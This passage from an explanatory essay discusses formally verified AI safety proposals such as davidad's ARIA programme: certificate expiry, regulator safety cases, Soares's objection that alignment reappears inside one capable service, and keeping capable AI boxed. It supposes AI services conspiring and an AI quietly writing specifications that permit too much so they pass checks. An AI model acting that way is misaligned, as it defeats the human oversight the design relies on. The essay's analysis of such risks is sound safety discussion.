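A company could keep policy terms short by letting software approve renewals, since a small checker can test a certificate quickly. This would fit ARIA's aim of using AI safely in areas where people must now oversee it. Automatic renewal would still catch a policy whose proof no longer fits the updated model, but it would not protect against lock-in, because people would not have a regular chance to decide that they no longer want the policy.

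An outside authority could reduce the competitive pressure by imposing the same terms on everyone. Ammann mentions a regulator that accepts a vendor's *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. She focuses on how the regulator could trust someone else's proof and how to keep sensitive details private. She doesn't suggest that the regulator's acceptance should lapse after a fixed period, but a regulator that already checks certificates could add an expiry date without new mathematics.

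### Does the hard problem come back inside the box?

In a reply to Drexler, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, raised an objection that would apply even if every developer accepted the limits. A commenter raised it again under davidad's 2022 post. Soares expected dividing AI into separate services to fail, because either none of the services would be intelligent enough to matter, or one would be, and people would then face the whole alignment problem inside that service. A limit on the deployed policy would do nothing about a dangerous system that helped to design it.

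davidad replied that the highly capable component in his design is the one that searches for plans and policies. Formal specifications direct it towards the intended objective, and model checking tests what it produces. So he accepts that the dangerous intelligence has to exist somewhere, and he tries to put it where people can check its output without trusting it. Another commenter defended the idea of services on different grounds. It doesn't assume that each service has limited intelligence, only that very intelligent systems would find it hard to conspire under conditions that people can easily create.

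A further comment was that the dangerous step might be building a system that acquires understanding humans don't have, which could happen earlier, while AI is writing the world model. davidad thought that at this stage AI would mostly organise science people already understand, and that its superhuman ingenuity would go into the later engineering, which the checker can test against the model.

If Hatfield-Dodds is right about the state of microbiology, that answer is weakest for pandemics, because an AI would have to discover the facts that go into the model. People would struggle to audit a model containing discoveries they didn't understand.

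davidad's answer also requires the capable AI to stay in its box. The £18 million award would have paid for a prototype of that arrangement, with its own governance and security. Without it, the programme relies on frontier models from companies that already sell them to the public. Those models now help to write the world models, the specifications and the proofs. Ammann says that nobody needs to trust them blindly, but that how useful they are still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She leaves open whether developers will be able to steer frontier models through 2030. If they can't, the checker will still reject a false proof, but only a careful human reader will notice a specification that an AI has quietly written to permit too much.
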